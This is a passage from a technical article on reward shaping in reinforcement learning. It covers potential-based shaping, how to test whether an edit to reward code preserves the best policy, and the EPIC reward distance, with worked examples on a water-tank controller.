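Rearranging gives γE[Φ(s', a')] − Φ(s, a) = A(s, a). Once Φ has converged, the shaping term therefore equals, on average, the bonus it was supposed to replace, and it can change the best policy in the same way.

Behboudian and colleagues reproduced the faster learning with good advice in the grid and on cart-pole, but the original experiments had not tested misleading advice. Their corrected method preserved the best policy, but good advice no longer sped up learning. They propose leaving the reward unchanged and instead biasing the learner's choice of actions towards the advice, with a bias that fades to zero.

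A reviewer can easily see in a diff that a potential function takes an action as an argument. They then have to check whether the code that selects actions adds the potential back, and that code may be in a different file.

### Several learners

When several controllers learn together, the best policy for one depends on what the others do. The usual solution concept is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) prove in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* that potential-based shaping leaves the set of Nash equilibria unchanged. Each player can have its own potential, as long as it is zero at terminal states. As in the Q-value proof for a single learner, they subtract Φᵢ(s), this time from both sides of the inequality that must hold for player i to gain nothing by deviating.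 They also prove the converse, that a term without this form can change the equilibria of some game.

The set of equilibria may include some that are worse than others. Suppose two pumps feed the tank, each through pipe A or pipe B. Each pump earns 10 if both use A, 6 if both use B, and nothing if they choose differently. Both using A and both using B are equilibria, because a pump that switches alone earns nothing. A potential that gives early credit for preparing pipe B could steer training towards B, where each pump earns 4 less than with A, even though shaping leaves the set of equilibria unchanged.

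The reviewer should check the term added to every learner's reward, because a bonus that isn't potential-based can alter the equilibria even if only one learner receives it. Bahrpeyma warns that such bonuses can appear to speed up learning when they have changed the game.

### The same best policy but different training results

Even if all these conditions hold, the theorem only describes the best policy, and training may stop before finding it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured how much difference this makes by training agents in two navigation tasks on a nine-by-nine grid. In one, a wall with a single gap separates the start from the goal. In the other, a line of lava replaces the wall, and stepping into it ends the run with no reward. Reaching the goal earns between 0.1 and 1, with more for a faster route. The map changes after every run. The agent has no memory and sees only a seven-by-seven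 or five-by-five square of cells.

All 160 training runs used PPO, a common algorithm that adjusts a neural network's policy in small increments. Each condition had ten runs of three million steps, and conditions differed only in the added reward. One potential was the negative of the straight-line distance to the goal, and another was the negative of the shortest path length around obstacles. Both were scaled to −1 at the start and set to zero at terminal states. A third added term rewarded reductions in straight-line distance to the goal but did not penalize increases, so it was not potential-based.

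The table gives the average area under the success curve, which is close to 1 if an agent learns quickly and reliably and 0 if it never succeeds.

| Added term | Wall, 7×7 view | Lava, 7×7 view | Wall, 5×5 view | Lava, 5×5 view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Straight-line potential | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| Shortest-path potential | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
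| Progress bonus without a charge for retreat | 0.00 | 0.00 | not tested | not tested |

The first three rows have the same best policy, apart from the small effect of the time limit. The shortest-path potential helped a lot in the lava task, where agents without shaping usually failed because they couldn't find the gap. In the wall task with the smaller view, the straight-line potential made learning worse (p = 0.002). With the shortest-path potential, three of the ten agents in that task never learned to reach the goal, while all ten succeeded without shaping. The shortest-path potential did more harm on average than the straight-line one, but its effect varied so much between runs that it wasn't statistically significant.

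The progress bonus, computed as max(0, Φ(s') − Φ(s)), failed in all 20 runs. Moving back and forth between two cells takes six actions, including turns, and earns up to 0.118 each time. Repeated forever, this is worth about 2.0 after discounting, twice the highest possible reward for reaching the goal. A reviewer should therefore be suspicious of any shaping term with its negative values cut off.

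Shaping also made the agent die more often during training. With the larger view, the share of runs ending in lava during the first 500,000 steps rose from 22.5% without shaping to 53.3% under the straight-line potential. The potentials are negative everywhere except at terminal states, where they are zero, so stepping into lava raises the potential. Halfway to the goal, that step earns a shaping reward of about +0.5 under the straight-line potential, while the best step towards the goal earns about +0.12. Over a whole run, the discounted shaping total is the same whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so dying is never the best policy. But an agent that has just started learning responds to the large immediate reward. The extra accidents would matter for a controller that trains on real equipment, even if its finished policy were perfect.

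Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried to explain the three failed runs that used the shortest-path potential. A negative potential adds a small bonus on every step, even when the agent stands still. In the failed runs, agents that ran out of time collected an undiscounted total reward of 2.51 to 2.77, while those that reached the goal collected 2.11 to 2.14. The discounted objective still favours reaching the goal, but PPO learns from rewards over shorter stretches, so the bonus looked like a plausible cause.

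In one test, adding 1 to the potential of every non-terminal state turned the shaping bonus into a small cost. The shift lowers the discounted total of every run that reaches a terminal state by exactly 1, so the ranking of policies barely changes, but two of ten agents still never learned. The shift also lowered the shaping term on the final step into the goal by 1, to about −0.92, which cancelled most of the task reward. Müller and Kudenko avoid losing the whole goal reward by capping their potential at 0.9 when the goal is worth 1.

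Hounwanou and colleagues warn that a bad potential can slow learning without limit. Their pilot didn't measure this effect for potentials from a language model, because they switched shaping off to save computing time. Bahrpeyma notes that rescaling rewards during training can change the balance between the task reward and the shaping term.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar suggest two explanations for the failed runs. One is this kind of rescaling, which their agents used. The other is that an agent with a small view can't estimate values that depend on its position on the full map. They tested neither explanation, and their results come from two small tasks and one PPO configuration. A reviewer wouldn't see the rescaling or the size of the agent's view in the reward code.

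## Testing whether a code change is equivalent to the original

For a plant as small as the tank, a reviewer can work out whether a change alters the best policy without training anything. Whether the changed code counts as equivalent to the original depends on the definition of equivalence.

### Three standards of equivalence

Under the strictest standard, two rewards must have the same optimal policies in every environment with the given states, actions and discount factor. They meet this standard if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a potential-based term. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) uses this condition to define equivalence and introduces EPIC, a distance between rewards that ignores shaping. Adding a constant c to every reward also meets the standard, because it is the same as shaping with a potential of c/(γ − 1) in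 every state.

The second standard requires the same policy ordering in one particular plant, and the third requires only the same best policies in that plant. Each standard permits more changes than the one before.

| What has to stay the same | Changes to the reward that preserve it |
|---|---|
| Best policies in every plant | Shaping and positive scaling |
| Policy ordering in one plant | Shaping, positive scaling and S'-redistribution |
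| Best policies in one plant | All of these, plus any change that keeps the same actions best in every state |

The second row is exact. *STARC* cites a proof that two rewards order a plant's policies identically if and only if these three operations turn one into the other. The first row has a few exceptions. Suppose a reward is 1 for one action in one state and 0 otherwise, and an edit makes the reward for that action 1 or 2, depending on where the action leads. No combination of scaling and shaping turns one reward into the other, but in any given plant the edit multiplies the expected reward for that action by a number between 1 and 2, so the ordering never changes.

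The strictest standard refers only to the best policies, but Jenner and colleagues show that any added term meeting it for every base reward also preserves the ordering of all policies. One possible base reward is zero everywhere, which makes all policies tie for best. The added term must keep them tied, so it must add the same amount to every policy's return. It therefore preserves the ordering under any other base reward too.

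S'-redistribution changes the rewards for different next states while keeping the expected reward of each state and action the same. Suppose a code change affects the tank's reward only when the valve opens, adding 99 if the maintenance flag is on at the next step and subtracting 1 if it is off. If the flag is on 1% of the time, the average change is 0.01 × 99 − 0.99 × 1 = 0, so every policy keeps its expected return.

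This depends on p. The term adds 100p − 1 to each opening on average, and opening costs 2 in base reward, so the controller does better by opening once p exceeds 0.03. If the flag comes on 5% of the time at another site, always opening has an expected return of 300 under the edited reward, against 100 for holding. Skalse and colleagues prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* that the failure can be complete. For any list of target rewards, some S'-redistribution is invisible under the first set of transition probabilities and produces exactly those expected rewards under a second set, for every state and action whose probabilities differ. A reviewer who tests in a simulator should therefore not carry a verdict based on S'-redistribution over to the real plant. (If the reward code never reads the next state, there is nothing to redistribute.)

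For the third standard, Skalse and colleagues give an exact condition. There must be a number Ψ(s) for each state such that

E[R'(s, a, S') + γΨ(S')] ≤ Ψ(s)

where R' is the new reward, with equality for the actions that were best before and for no others. These numbers are the optimal values under the new reward. They also suggest that preserving the whole ordering may be more prudent, since training algorithms often don't find the best policy. Jueng's pit edit at +5 met the third standard and failed the second.

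### Applying the standards to the tank

In the tank example, the last two standards depend only on four numbers, one for each state. Each number is how much the controller gains or loses by opening once and then holding forever, compared with always holding. Under the original reward, the controller loses 2 in every state.

A dimension count in *STARC* explains why four numbers are enough. A reward for four states and two actions has 4 × 2 × 4 = 32 entries, and shaping and S'-redistribution account for all but 4 × (2 − 1) = 4 of those dimensions. The policy ordering is unchanged exactly when the four new numbers are a positive multiple of the old four. Holding remains the only best action in every state exactly when all four new numbers are negative.

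| Reward | Normal, flag off | Normal, flag on | Low, flag off | Low, flag on | Same ordering? | Same best policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | | |
| Change 1 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | yes | yes |
| Change 2 (bonus of 3) | +0.97 | +0.97 | −2.03 | −2.03 | no | no |
| Change 2 with a bonus of 1 | −1.01 | −1.01 | −2.01 | −2.01 | no | yes |
| Change 3 | −2 | +8 | −2 | +8 | no | no |
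| Change 4 | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 | yes | yes |

Change 4, the 0.5 penalty for valve wear, isn't potential-based, because it treats two actions differently even when they lead to the same next state. But it still preserves the ordering of policies here, because opening the valve always lowers the level in this tank. On every transition that can occur, the new reward therefore equals 1.25 times the old one minus 0.25, which is a positive scaling plus a constant shift.

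Change 4 still fails the strictest standard. Suppose another plant reaches the normal level 90% of the time after opening and 80% of the time after holding. The original reward averages 0.8 for opening and 0.6 for holding, so opening is better. The wear charge cuts the average for opening to 0.3, which makes holding better. This reversal is a fault unless the team wants the reward to account for wear.

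### Reading the potential off the code

The strictest standard is the only one a reviewer can check from the reward code and the discount factor alone. To check it, the reviewer looks for a potential function that accounts for the added term.

1. Call the old and the new reward code on the same s, a and s', and subtract to get F(s, a, s'). Switch off any randomness or running normalisation first.
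2. Check that F is the same for every action that connects the same two states. A potential-based term never depends on the action.
3. Call the code with s' = s. If a potential exists, F(s, s) = γΦ(s) − Φ(s), so Φ(s) = −F(s, s)/(1 − γ).
4. Check that F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s) on every other transition.

The third step leaves no freedom in the choice of Φ, so a single mismatch in the fourth rules out every potential function.

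Change 1 adds −0.05 when the level stays normal and nothing when it stays low. Step 3 gives Φ(normal) = 0.05/0.01 = 5 and Φ(low) = 0. With these values, the change should add −5 when the level goes from normal to low and 0.99 × 5 = 4.95 when it goes from low to normal. The code adds these amounts, so Change 1 passes.

Change 2 adds nothing when the level stays the same, so Φ must be zero at both levels. Potential-based shaping would then add nothing for recovery, but Change 2 adds 3.

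If the controller holds at the normal level and the flag stays off, the state doesn't change and Change 3 adds nothing. This requires 0 = 0.99Φ(s) − Φ(s), so Φ is zero in that state. The tank can reach all four states from there in one step, and Change 3 adds nothing on any of these moves because the flag was off when the controller acted. Each move therefore requires 0 = 0.99Φ(s') − 0, so Φ is zero in all four states and can't produce Change 3's bonus of 10.

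The same argument covers most conditional terms. Suppose the plant can stay in some state, and reach every other state from there, without triggering the term. Then Φ must be zero everywhere, so a term that is ever non-zero cannot have potential form. A bonus added only when something rare happens, with no penalty before or after, fails the test however small it is.

The test also catches some errors that break the shaping guarantee. If the programmer left out γ and wrote Φ(s') − Φ(s), the added term is zero whenever the state stays the same, so step 3 gives a potential of zero and step 4 fails. Terminal states need no special rule if the reviewer follows Jenner and colleagues in treating them as states that the run never leaves. Nothing is added after a run ends, so step 3 gives them a potential of zero. If the code assigned the tank's shut-down state a potential of K, step 4 shows a mismatch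 of 0.99K on the move into it.

High discount factors can amplify rounding errors. At γ = 0.99, step 3 turns an error of 0.001 in F into an error of 0.1 in Φ. If these errors differ between states, the predictions in step 4 can be off by about 0.2. It is safer to use step 3 to find Φ for only one state, then calculate Φ for the others from single moves with Φ(s') = (F(s, s') + Φ(s))/γ. The error from step 3 is then nearly the same in every state and almost cancels in step 4.

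### A conditional term that passes

A conditional term can have potential form if it later subtracts the reward it adds. Let Φ be 10 when the flag is on and the level is low, and 0 in the other three states.

| Move | Term adds |
|---|---|
| Into the low level with the flag on, from any other state | +9.9 |
| Staying there | −0.1 |
| Out of it, to any other state | −10 |
| Any other move | 0 |

In a diff, this looks much like Change 3. The controller gets 9.9 for opening at the right moment, and the condition holds only when the flag is on. Replaying a log in which the tank never left the normal level would show no difference.

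A controller that opens, arrives with the flag on and then holds receives 9.9 and loses 10 one step later, which is 9.9 after discounting, so the two cancel. If it stays with the flag on for more steps, it loses 0.1 on each of them and 10 when the flag goes off, and the discounted total is again zero. Since the tank starts at the normal level, where Φ is zero, the term does not change any policy's expected return.

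So a reviewer can't reject a term just because it is conditional, large or rarely active. The two halves of this term might also be in different functions or files, and a reviewer who read only the first half would see a bonus of 9.9. Calling the complete reward code from before and after the change avoids that mistake.

### Restricting the test to feasible transitions

Some reward code can't be called with s' = s. If the state includes a clock, for example, no state follows itself, and a simulator may not let you construct transitions that violate its physics. Jenner and colleagues therefore work with a transition graph, which lists the possible transitions, and ignore the reward code's output on all others.

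Without self-loops, the reviewer can get Φ(s) from any loop through s. If the plant returns to s after k steps and the discounted sum of the added term over those steps is G, then Φ(s) = −G/(1 − γ^k). If the plant never returns to s, the reviewer can use any infinite path from s, because the discounted sum of a potential-based term along it is −Φ(s). Under Change 1, holding forever from the low level adds 4.95 on the first step and −0.05 on each later step. The discounted sum is 4.95 − 4.95 = 0, which gives the correct potential of 0 for the low level.

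You can also skip the potential and compare two-step routes with the same start and end, like the two that showed earlier that Change 2 isn't potential-based. Jenner and colleagues call such a pair a diamond. In one diamond for Change 3, both routes start at the normal level with the flag on, and the flag is off for the next two steps. Holding twice adds 0, while opening and then holding adds 10, so this diamond alone is enough to reject the term.

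Passing on every diamond proves potential form only if any two moves from the same state can lead to a common state one step later. The tank meets this condition because holding returns it to normal from either level. But suppose a batch process sends material down one of two lines that rejoin after ten steps. The two lines form no diamond, so a bonus for choosing one of them could pass without having potential form.

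The restricted test can pass a harmful change if the list of feasible transitions omits one that can occur. Suppose an engineer adds 300 whenever the valve opens and the next level is normal, to reward the controller for finding a stuck valve. In the tank's model this never happens, so the term is zero on every feasible transition and passes. If the real valve sticks one time in a hundred, opening averages 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × 301 = 2.02 per step, more than the 1 from holding. The unrestricted test would have rejected the term at step 2, because opening and holding get different amounts for staying at the normal level. It makes sense to run the unrestricted test wherever the code allows it, and to use the restricted one when a failure might come only from transitions that can't occur.

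### Measuring how far a term is from potential form

The exact test gives a yes or a no. A least-squares version finds the potential that comes closest to the added term, by choosing Φ to minimise

Σ w(s, a, s') [F(s, a, s') − γΦ(s') + Φ(s)]²

where the sum runs over the feasible transitions and w is a positive weight for each. In a finite plant this is a system of linear equations with one unknown per state. Jenner and colleagues prove that every reward splits in exactly one way into a potential-based part and a residual of this kind, and that no other shaping gives a smaller residual. With γ below 1 and every state on some loop, the potential itself is unique as well. The residual is the part of the term that no potential explains, and it is zero if and only if the term has potential form on those transitions.

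For Change 2, with equal weights, the best fit is Φ(normal) ≈ −74.2 and Φ(low) ≈ −75.8.

| Move | Change 2 adds | Best potential adds | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| normal to normal | 0 | +0.74 | −0.74 |
| normal to low | 0 | −0.75 | +0.75 |
| low to normal | +3 | +2.25 | +0.75 |
| low to low | 0 | +0.76 | −0.76 |

The residual is easier to interpret than the original line of code. Apart from shaping, Change 2 adds about 0.75 to the reward whenever the controller changes level, in either direction, and subtracts about 0.75 when it stays at the same level. The author meant to reward recovery, but the change affects policies in the same way as a bonus for switching back and forth.

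Change 1 leaves no residual. For Change 3, the root-mean-square size of the term falls from 5 to about 3.5, so a potential can account for some of the term but far from all of it.

Residuals also reveal when a change has scaled the original reward. If the residual of the added term is k times that of the old reward, with k above −1, the new reward is the old one multiplied by 1 + k, plus shaping. The residual of Change 4 is about +0.25 for staying normal, −0.25 for staying low and close to zero otherwise. The original reward's residual has the same pattern but is four times as large, so k is 0.25, which gives the factor of 1.25 found earlier. The check needs repeating whenever another line of the reward changes, because the match depends on the old reward as well as the added term.

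The size of the residual depends on the weights, and continuous spaces have no neutral choice of weights because what counts as "uniform" depends on the units used to measure the state. A large mismatch on a transition with a tiny weight adds little to the total, so it helps to check the largest single residual as well.

### Large and continuous plants

The exact test checks the added term for every pair of states and every action, which is 32 combinations for the tank. A plant with ten sensors, each rounded to ten levels, has 10 billion states, so each action has 10²⁰ pairs of states, far too many to check.

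A reviewer can often reduce the number of cases to check by looking at which variables the added term uses. If it uses only the level and the flag, then the potential from step 3 also depends only on those two, and the reviewer only needs to check their combinations, however many other sensors the plant has. This works for a short added line, but doesn't help if the term comes from a neural network that takes the whole state as input.

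The alternative is to estimate the potential from data. For any fixed policy, the expected discounted sum of a potential-based term from state s onwards is −Φ(s), so a regression that estimates this sum also estimates the potential. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) uses a similar regression to pick one reward out of the many that explain an observed policy, and it works with large or continuous action spaces. Its error bounds have separate terms for limited data and for a model that can't represent the true answer. Both kinds of error would also leave a residual when testing a code change, even if the added term is exactly potential-based.

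An experiment in *STARC* suggests how large such errors can get. Skalse and colleagues took a simulated robot arm with an 11-dimensional state and compared its reward with a version that differed only by shaping. The correct distance was 0, but their estimate from samples was about 0.90. They estimated 1.26 for a reward with a second, less important target, and 1.71 for the exact opposite of the original. These estimates were in the right order, and they suggest the values were too high because the calculation adds up absolute values, so all noise increases the distance. A reviewer who saw only the 0.90 could not tell that the change was harmless.

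Samples can disprove potential form, since one clear mismatch is enough, but they can't prove it. Suppose a reviewer samples random transitions of the tank, with the flag on 1% of the time and the valve open half the time. Change 3 is active in 0.5% of them, so the reviewer needs about 600 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the flag came on one time in a million, the reviewer would need about 6 million samples. Samples from the current controller, which always holds, would never show the change.

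A potential can also fit a log perfectly when the added term isn't potential-based shaping. With continuous sensors, a run almost never returns to exactly the same state, so a log of 1,000 steps contains 1,001 different states. For any added term, the reviewer can choose any potential for the first state, then set the potential of the second to match the term's value on the first step, and so on. A good fit is evidence that the term is potential-based only if the data contain different routes between the same states, or if the potential has a simple enough form that it couldn't have fitted just any term.

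For a large plant, a proof has to come from the code. If the added line computes γΦ(s') − Φ(s), using the same function Φ for the next state s' and the current state s, the term has potential form in every state, including states that nobody has sampled.

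## EPIC, a distance that ignores shaping

Changes 2 and 4 both fail the exact test for potential form, but only Change 2 alters the tank's best policy. A distance between the old and new rewards might distinguish the two changes. One such distance, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), ranges from 0 to 1 and ignores both scale and shaping. Computing it requires evaluating both rewards on many transitions but not training a controller. Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC for rewards learned from human data, which have no readable code.

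The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes such distances as particularly suitable when the true reward is available for comparison. In a code review, the old reward code can stand in for the true reward.

EPIC first converts each reward to a standard form that shaping can't change, a step called canonicalisation. It then uses the Pearson distance to measure how closely the two standard forms agree.

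### Removing the potential

Canonicalisation needs a distribution over states and a distribution over actions. Let S and S' be two independent draws from the first and A a draw from the second. The canonical form of a reward R is

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')]

This is easier to read if m(s) stands for E[R(s, A, S')], the average reward for leaving state s, and M stands for the average of m over all states:

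C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γm(s') − m(s) − γM

The two middle terms are potential-based shaping with m as the potential, and the last term is a constant. Gleave and colleagues say in their conference slides that the mean reward for leaving any state is zero after this step.

To see why a potential cancels, suppose we add γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to R. This changes all four terms. E[Φ] denotes the average potential over the state distribution.

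| Term | Amount the potential adds |
|---|---|
| R(s, a, s') | γΦ(s') − Φ(s) |
| γm(s') | γ²E[Φ] − γΦ(s') |
| −m(s) | Φ(s) − γE[Φ] |
| −γM | γE[Φ] − γ²E[Φ] |

The right-hand column sums to zero, so the shaped and unshaped rewards have the same canonical form. This holds for any two distributions, as long as canonicalisation uses the same γ as the shaping term.

The proof also assumes that S and S' have the same distribution. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) shows that otherwise γE[Φ(S)] − γE[Φ(S')] is left over. With exact averages, this leftover is the same for every transition, so the second stage removes it. With a fixed log of data, the averages for different states may cover different next states, in which case the leftover varies and the second stage can't fully remove it. A reviewer who has the reward code can avoid this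 by running the code on the same sample of next states every time.

### Comparing what is left

The second stage draws transitions from the coverage distribution and computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards. The EPIC distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). It is 0 for a perfect positive correlation, about 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for a perfect negative one. Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant leaves the correlation unchanged. (If a canonical reward is constant, the correlation is undefined.)

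EPIC is a pseudometric. The distance from a reward to itself is zero, the order of the two rewards doesn't matter, and the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. The third property, the triangle inequality, can be proved by rescaling each canonical reward to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average squared difference between two rescaled rewards is 2(1 − ρ), which is four times the squared Pearson distance. The Pearson distance is therefore half of an ordinary root-mean-square distance, which satisfies the triangle inequality. In a review, the sum of the distances between successive versions is therefore an upper bound on the distance between the first version and the latest, provided every comparison uses the same distributions.

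The state and action distributions determine the averages that canonicalisation uses to remove the potential, and the coverage distribution determines how much each transition counts in the correlation. Gleave and colleagues recommend broad state and action distributions, so that no single transition has much influence on the averages. In the tank, with all four states and both actions equally likely, changing the reward by 10 on one transition moves the canonicalising terms by at most about 1.6.

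The coverage distribution is harder to choose. According to the slides, narrow coverage overestimates the similarity of two rewards and broad coverage underestimates it. If a state is in neither the coverage distribution nor the state distribution, the reward there has no effect on the distance.

### Scoring the tank's changes

For the tank, we draw the state, action and next state independently, with both levels and both actions equally likely. How often the maintenance flag is set would affect the score for Change 3, but not for Changes 1, 2 and 4, which never use the flag.

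The original reward is +1 or −1 depending on the next level, so the average reward for leaving either level is 0. Canonicalisation therefore leaves the reward unchanged.

Under Change 1, the average reward is (0.95 − 6)/2 = −2.525 for leaving the normal level and (5.95 − 1)/2 = 2.475 for leaving the low level, and M is −0.025. For staying at the normal level, the canonical reward is

0.95 + 0.99 × (−2.525) + 2.525 + 0.99 × 0.025 = 1

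which matches the original. Under Change 2, the averages are 0 for the normal level and (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 for the low level, and M is 0.75. The table gives the results for every move.

| Move | Original, canonical | Change 1, raw | Change 1, canonical | Change 2, raw | Change 2, canonical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| normal to normal | +1 | +0.95 | +1 | +1 | +0.2575 |
| normal to low | −1 | −6 | −1 | −1 | −0.2575 |
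| low to normal | +1 | +5.95 | +1 | +4 | +1.7575 |
| low to low | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1.7575 |

As a check, the two canonical rewards for leaving a level should cancel, and they do in every column. Change 1 matches the original reward exactly, so its distance from the original is 0.

The canonical columns all have mean 0, so the correlation between two of them is their average product divided by the product of their root-mean-square sizes. For Change 2, the average product with the original is (0.2575 + 0.2575 + 1.7575 + 1.7575)/4 = 1.0075. The root-mean-square size is 1 for the original and about 1.256 for Change 2. The correlation is therefore 1.0075/1.256 ≈ 0.802, and the distance is √((1 − 0.802)/2) ≈ 0.31.

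Change 4 subtracts 0.5 for opening, which lowers the average reward for leaving every state to −0.25. Canonicalisation adds 0.25 back to every reward. The canonical rewards are +1.25 for holding and reaching normal, −0.75 for holding and reaching low, +0.75 for opening and reaching normal, and −1.25 for opening and reaching low. Their average product with the original is 1 and their root-mean-square size is √1.0625 ≈ 1.031, so the correlation is about 0.970 and the distance is about 0.12.

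These scores put the three changes in a sensible order. Without canonicalisation, the Pearson distance is about 0.31 for Change 1 and 0.27 for Change 2, so the harmless Change 1 looks worse than the harmful Change 2. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) uses the Pearson distance alone as a simplified form of EPIC for rewards that depend only on the state. This is risky for reward code, where shaping terms depend on two states.

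However, these scores don't give a general cut-off distance above which a change alters the best policy. With the recovery bonus reduced from 3 to 1, Change 2 no longer alters the best policy, and its distance is about 0.12. The best policy changes at a bonus of about 2.02, where the distance is about 0.23, but with a different kind of term it would change at a different distance.

In the tank example with a missing discount factor, the distance changes abruptly. Canonicalisation removes the true shaping from Φ(s') − Φ(s) and leaves the residue of 0.01·Φ(s'), with Φ(normal) again 0. If Φ(low) is 250, the canonical reward is +0.25 for reaching the low level and −0.25 for reaching normal. This reverses the original ordering, and the distance is 1. If Φ(low) is 100, the canonical reward is still higher for the normal level, and the distance is 0 because EPIC ignores scale. The distance stays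 at 0 until Φ(low) reaches 200, where the best policy flips. It correctly reflects whether the best policy has changed on both sides of that point, but it doesn't show that the advantage of holding is shrinking.

### How distance limits regret

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance implies a small regret in a plant with finitely many states and actions. Let R_A be the original reward, R_B the edited one and D the distance between them. If a team trains the best policy for R_B and then measures it by R_A, the regret is at most

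16K‖R_A‖₂ D/(1 − γ)

Here ‖R_A‖₂ is the root-mean-square size of the original reward. K must be large enough that, at every time step, the best policy for either reward makes no transition more than K times as often as the coverage distribution samples it. If either policy makes a transition that the coverage distribution never samples, no finite K is large enough and the bound doesn't apply.

The factor of 16 comes from the steps of the proof:

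1. Scale both canonical rewards to a root-mean-square size of 1. Their root-mean-square difference is then 2D, so their average absolute difference is at most 2D.
2. For either best policy, the expected difference per step is at most K times as large. Adding up the discounted steps gives a difference in return of at most 2KD/(1 − γ).
3. The regret is no larger than the sum of two such differences, which gives 4KD/(1 − γ).
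4. Canonicalisation can make a reward up to four times larger in root-mean-square size. Undoing the scaling therefore multiplies the limit by up to 4‖R_A‖₂.

In the tank, the best policy under the original reward always moves from normal to normal by holding. The coverage distribution samples this transition one time in eight, so K is 8 if the distribution also draws the flag as often as the plant does. The alternating policy, which is best under Change 2, gives the same K. With ‖R_A‖₂ = 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 12,800 × D. For Change 2 this is about 4,000, although the actual regret is 100.5 and no policy in the tank can have a regret above 200. Canonicalisation doesn't enlarge the tank's original reward, so the factor of four in the last step can be dropped here, but the bound is still about 1,000.

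The full bound falls below 200 only when D is below about 0.016. It is even weaker in larger plants because, with uniform coverage, K can be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions. For a plant with two actions and ten sensors at ten levels each, that is 2 × 10²⁰. The bound is most informative at a distance of zero, where it guarantees no regret if the coverage is adequate. Skalse and colleagues later argued that no distance built like EPIC is sound under their own definition.

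Continuous plants need another assumption, because a reward could change on a set of transitions too small to affect any average. Gleave and colleagues rule this out by requiring the reward to change no faster than a fixed rate between nearby transitions. Their bound replaces K with a measure of how far the policies' transitions lie from those in the coverage distribution. A conditional term that switches on at a sharp threshold in a sensor reading breaks the rate limit, so the continuous version of the bound doesn't cover it.

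### Why a large distance doesn't prove harm

No reward distance can give a positive lower bound on regret in every environment. Suppose the tank's valve is disconnected and the next level is random, whatever the controller does. Reversing the sign of the reward gives an EPIC distance of 1, the maximum, but the regret is zero because every policy has the same expected return under the original reward.

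Gleave and colleagues give the general form of this example, in which the next state is always random. The example works only if the reward doesn't depend on the action. For instance, a wear penalty on the open action would still make some policies better than others with the valve disconnected. But a lower bound would have to hold for every pair of rewards and every environment, so one counterexample is enough to rule it out.

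### Tests on designed and learned rewards

Gleave and colleagues first compared hand-designed rewards in a three-by-three gridworld, where they could calculate the distances exactly. Sparse and Dense looked quite different, but the distance between them was 0 because they differed only by scale and shaping. The distance between Path and Cliff was 0.27. These two rewards have the same best policy if moves always succeed, but if the agent can slip, the best policy for Cliff takes a longer route, accepting a penalty of 1 to avoid the risk of a penalty of 4. A distance of 0.27 is therefore reasonable for a reviewer who doesn't know whether the agent can slip, but it is a false alarm for one who knows it can't.

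They also compared EPIC with two simpler methods:

- Episode Return Correlation (ERC) runs many episodes, adds up each episode's reward under both functions and takes the Pearson distance between the totals.
- Nearest Point in Equivalence Class (NPEC) searches the rewards equivalent to the first for the one closest to the second. It then divides that distance by the corresponding distance from a reward of zero.

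In PointMass, an agent accelerates left or right along a line and tries to reach the centre. One reward function gives 1 near the centre, and a second adds shaping. The estimated EPIC distances between pairs of equivalent rewards were below 0.001. For one such pair, the NPEC distance was 0.58 and the ERC distance was 0.56.

ERC fails because the agent starts in a random position. Shaping lowers each episode's total by Φ(s₀), which varies with the start, so it adds variation unrelated to behaviour. A large enough potential can push the ERC distance almost anywhere between 0 and 1. In the tank, every run starts at the normal level and Change 1 lowers every total by 5, so ERC would handle it correctly. NPEC allows for shaping in theory, but its search is unreliable. In two simulated walking tasks, NPEC's estimates often exceeded 1, the maximum possible true value.

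Gleave and colleagues timed each method on 25 comparisons in PointMass.

| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| EPIC, small sample | 17 seconds |
| ERC | 23 minutes |
| EPIC, full sample | 1 hour 52 minutes |
| Training controllers with PPO | 4 hours 6 minutes |
| NPEC | 8 hours 16 minutes |

The main text gives 31 hours for NPEC, which conflicts with the table in the appendix. The training time is an estimate based on one run. Even the small EPIC sample had 95% confidence intervals no wider than about 0.023. It needed nearly 17 million calls to the reward functions, and the full sample needed about a billion, because EPIC compares each sampled transition against a second sample to compute the averages. That many calls is practical for short reward code but might not be for a slow simulator.

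The most useful test for predicting behaviour was PointMaze, in which an agent has to get round a wall to a goal. Gleave and colleagues learned four rewards and measured each one's distance from the true reward, using transitions from a random policy, an expert policy and a mixture of the two. Then they trained new controllers on each reward and scored them by the true reward, first in the same maze and then with the wall moved.

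| Reward learned from | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Return, same maze | Return, new maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preferences between runs | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Demonstrations, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Demonstrations, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

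Controllers trained on the true reward scored −5.2 in the first maze and −6.6 in the second. The distances separate the two good rewards from the two bad ones, and the ranking is the same for all three coverage distributions. Within the good pair, though, the reward further from the true one did better in the new maze. Four rewards in two well-separated groups are also weak evidence of how EPIC would rank small edits. A fifth reward, Mirage, was built to defeat such methods. It measured close to the true reward under the random and expert policies and far from it only under the mixture.

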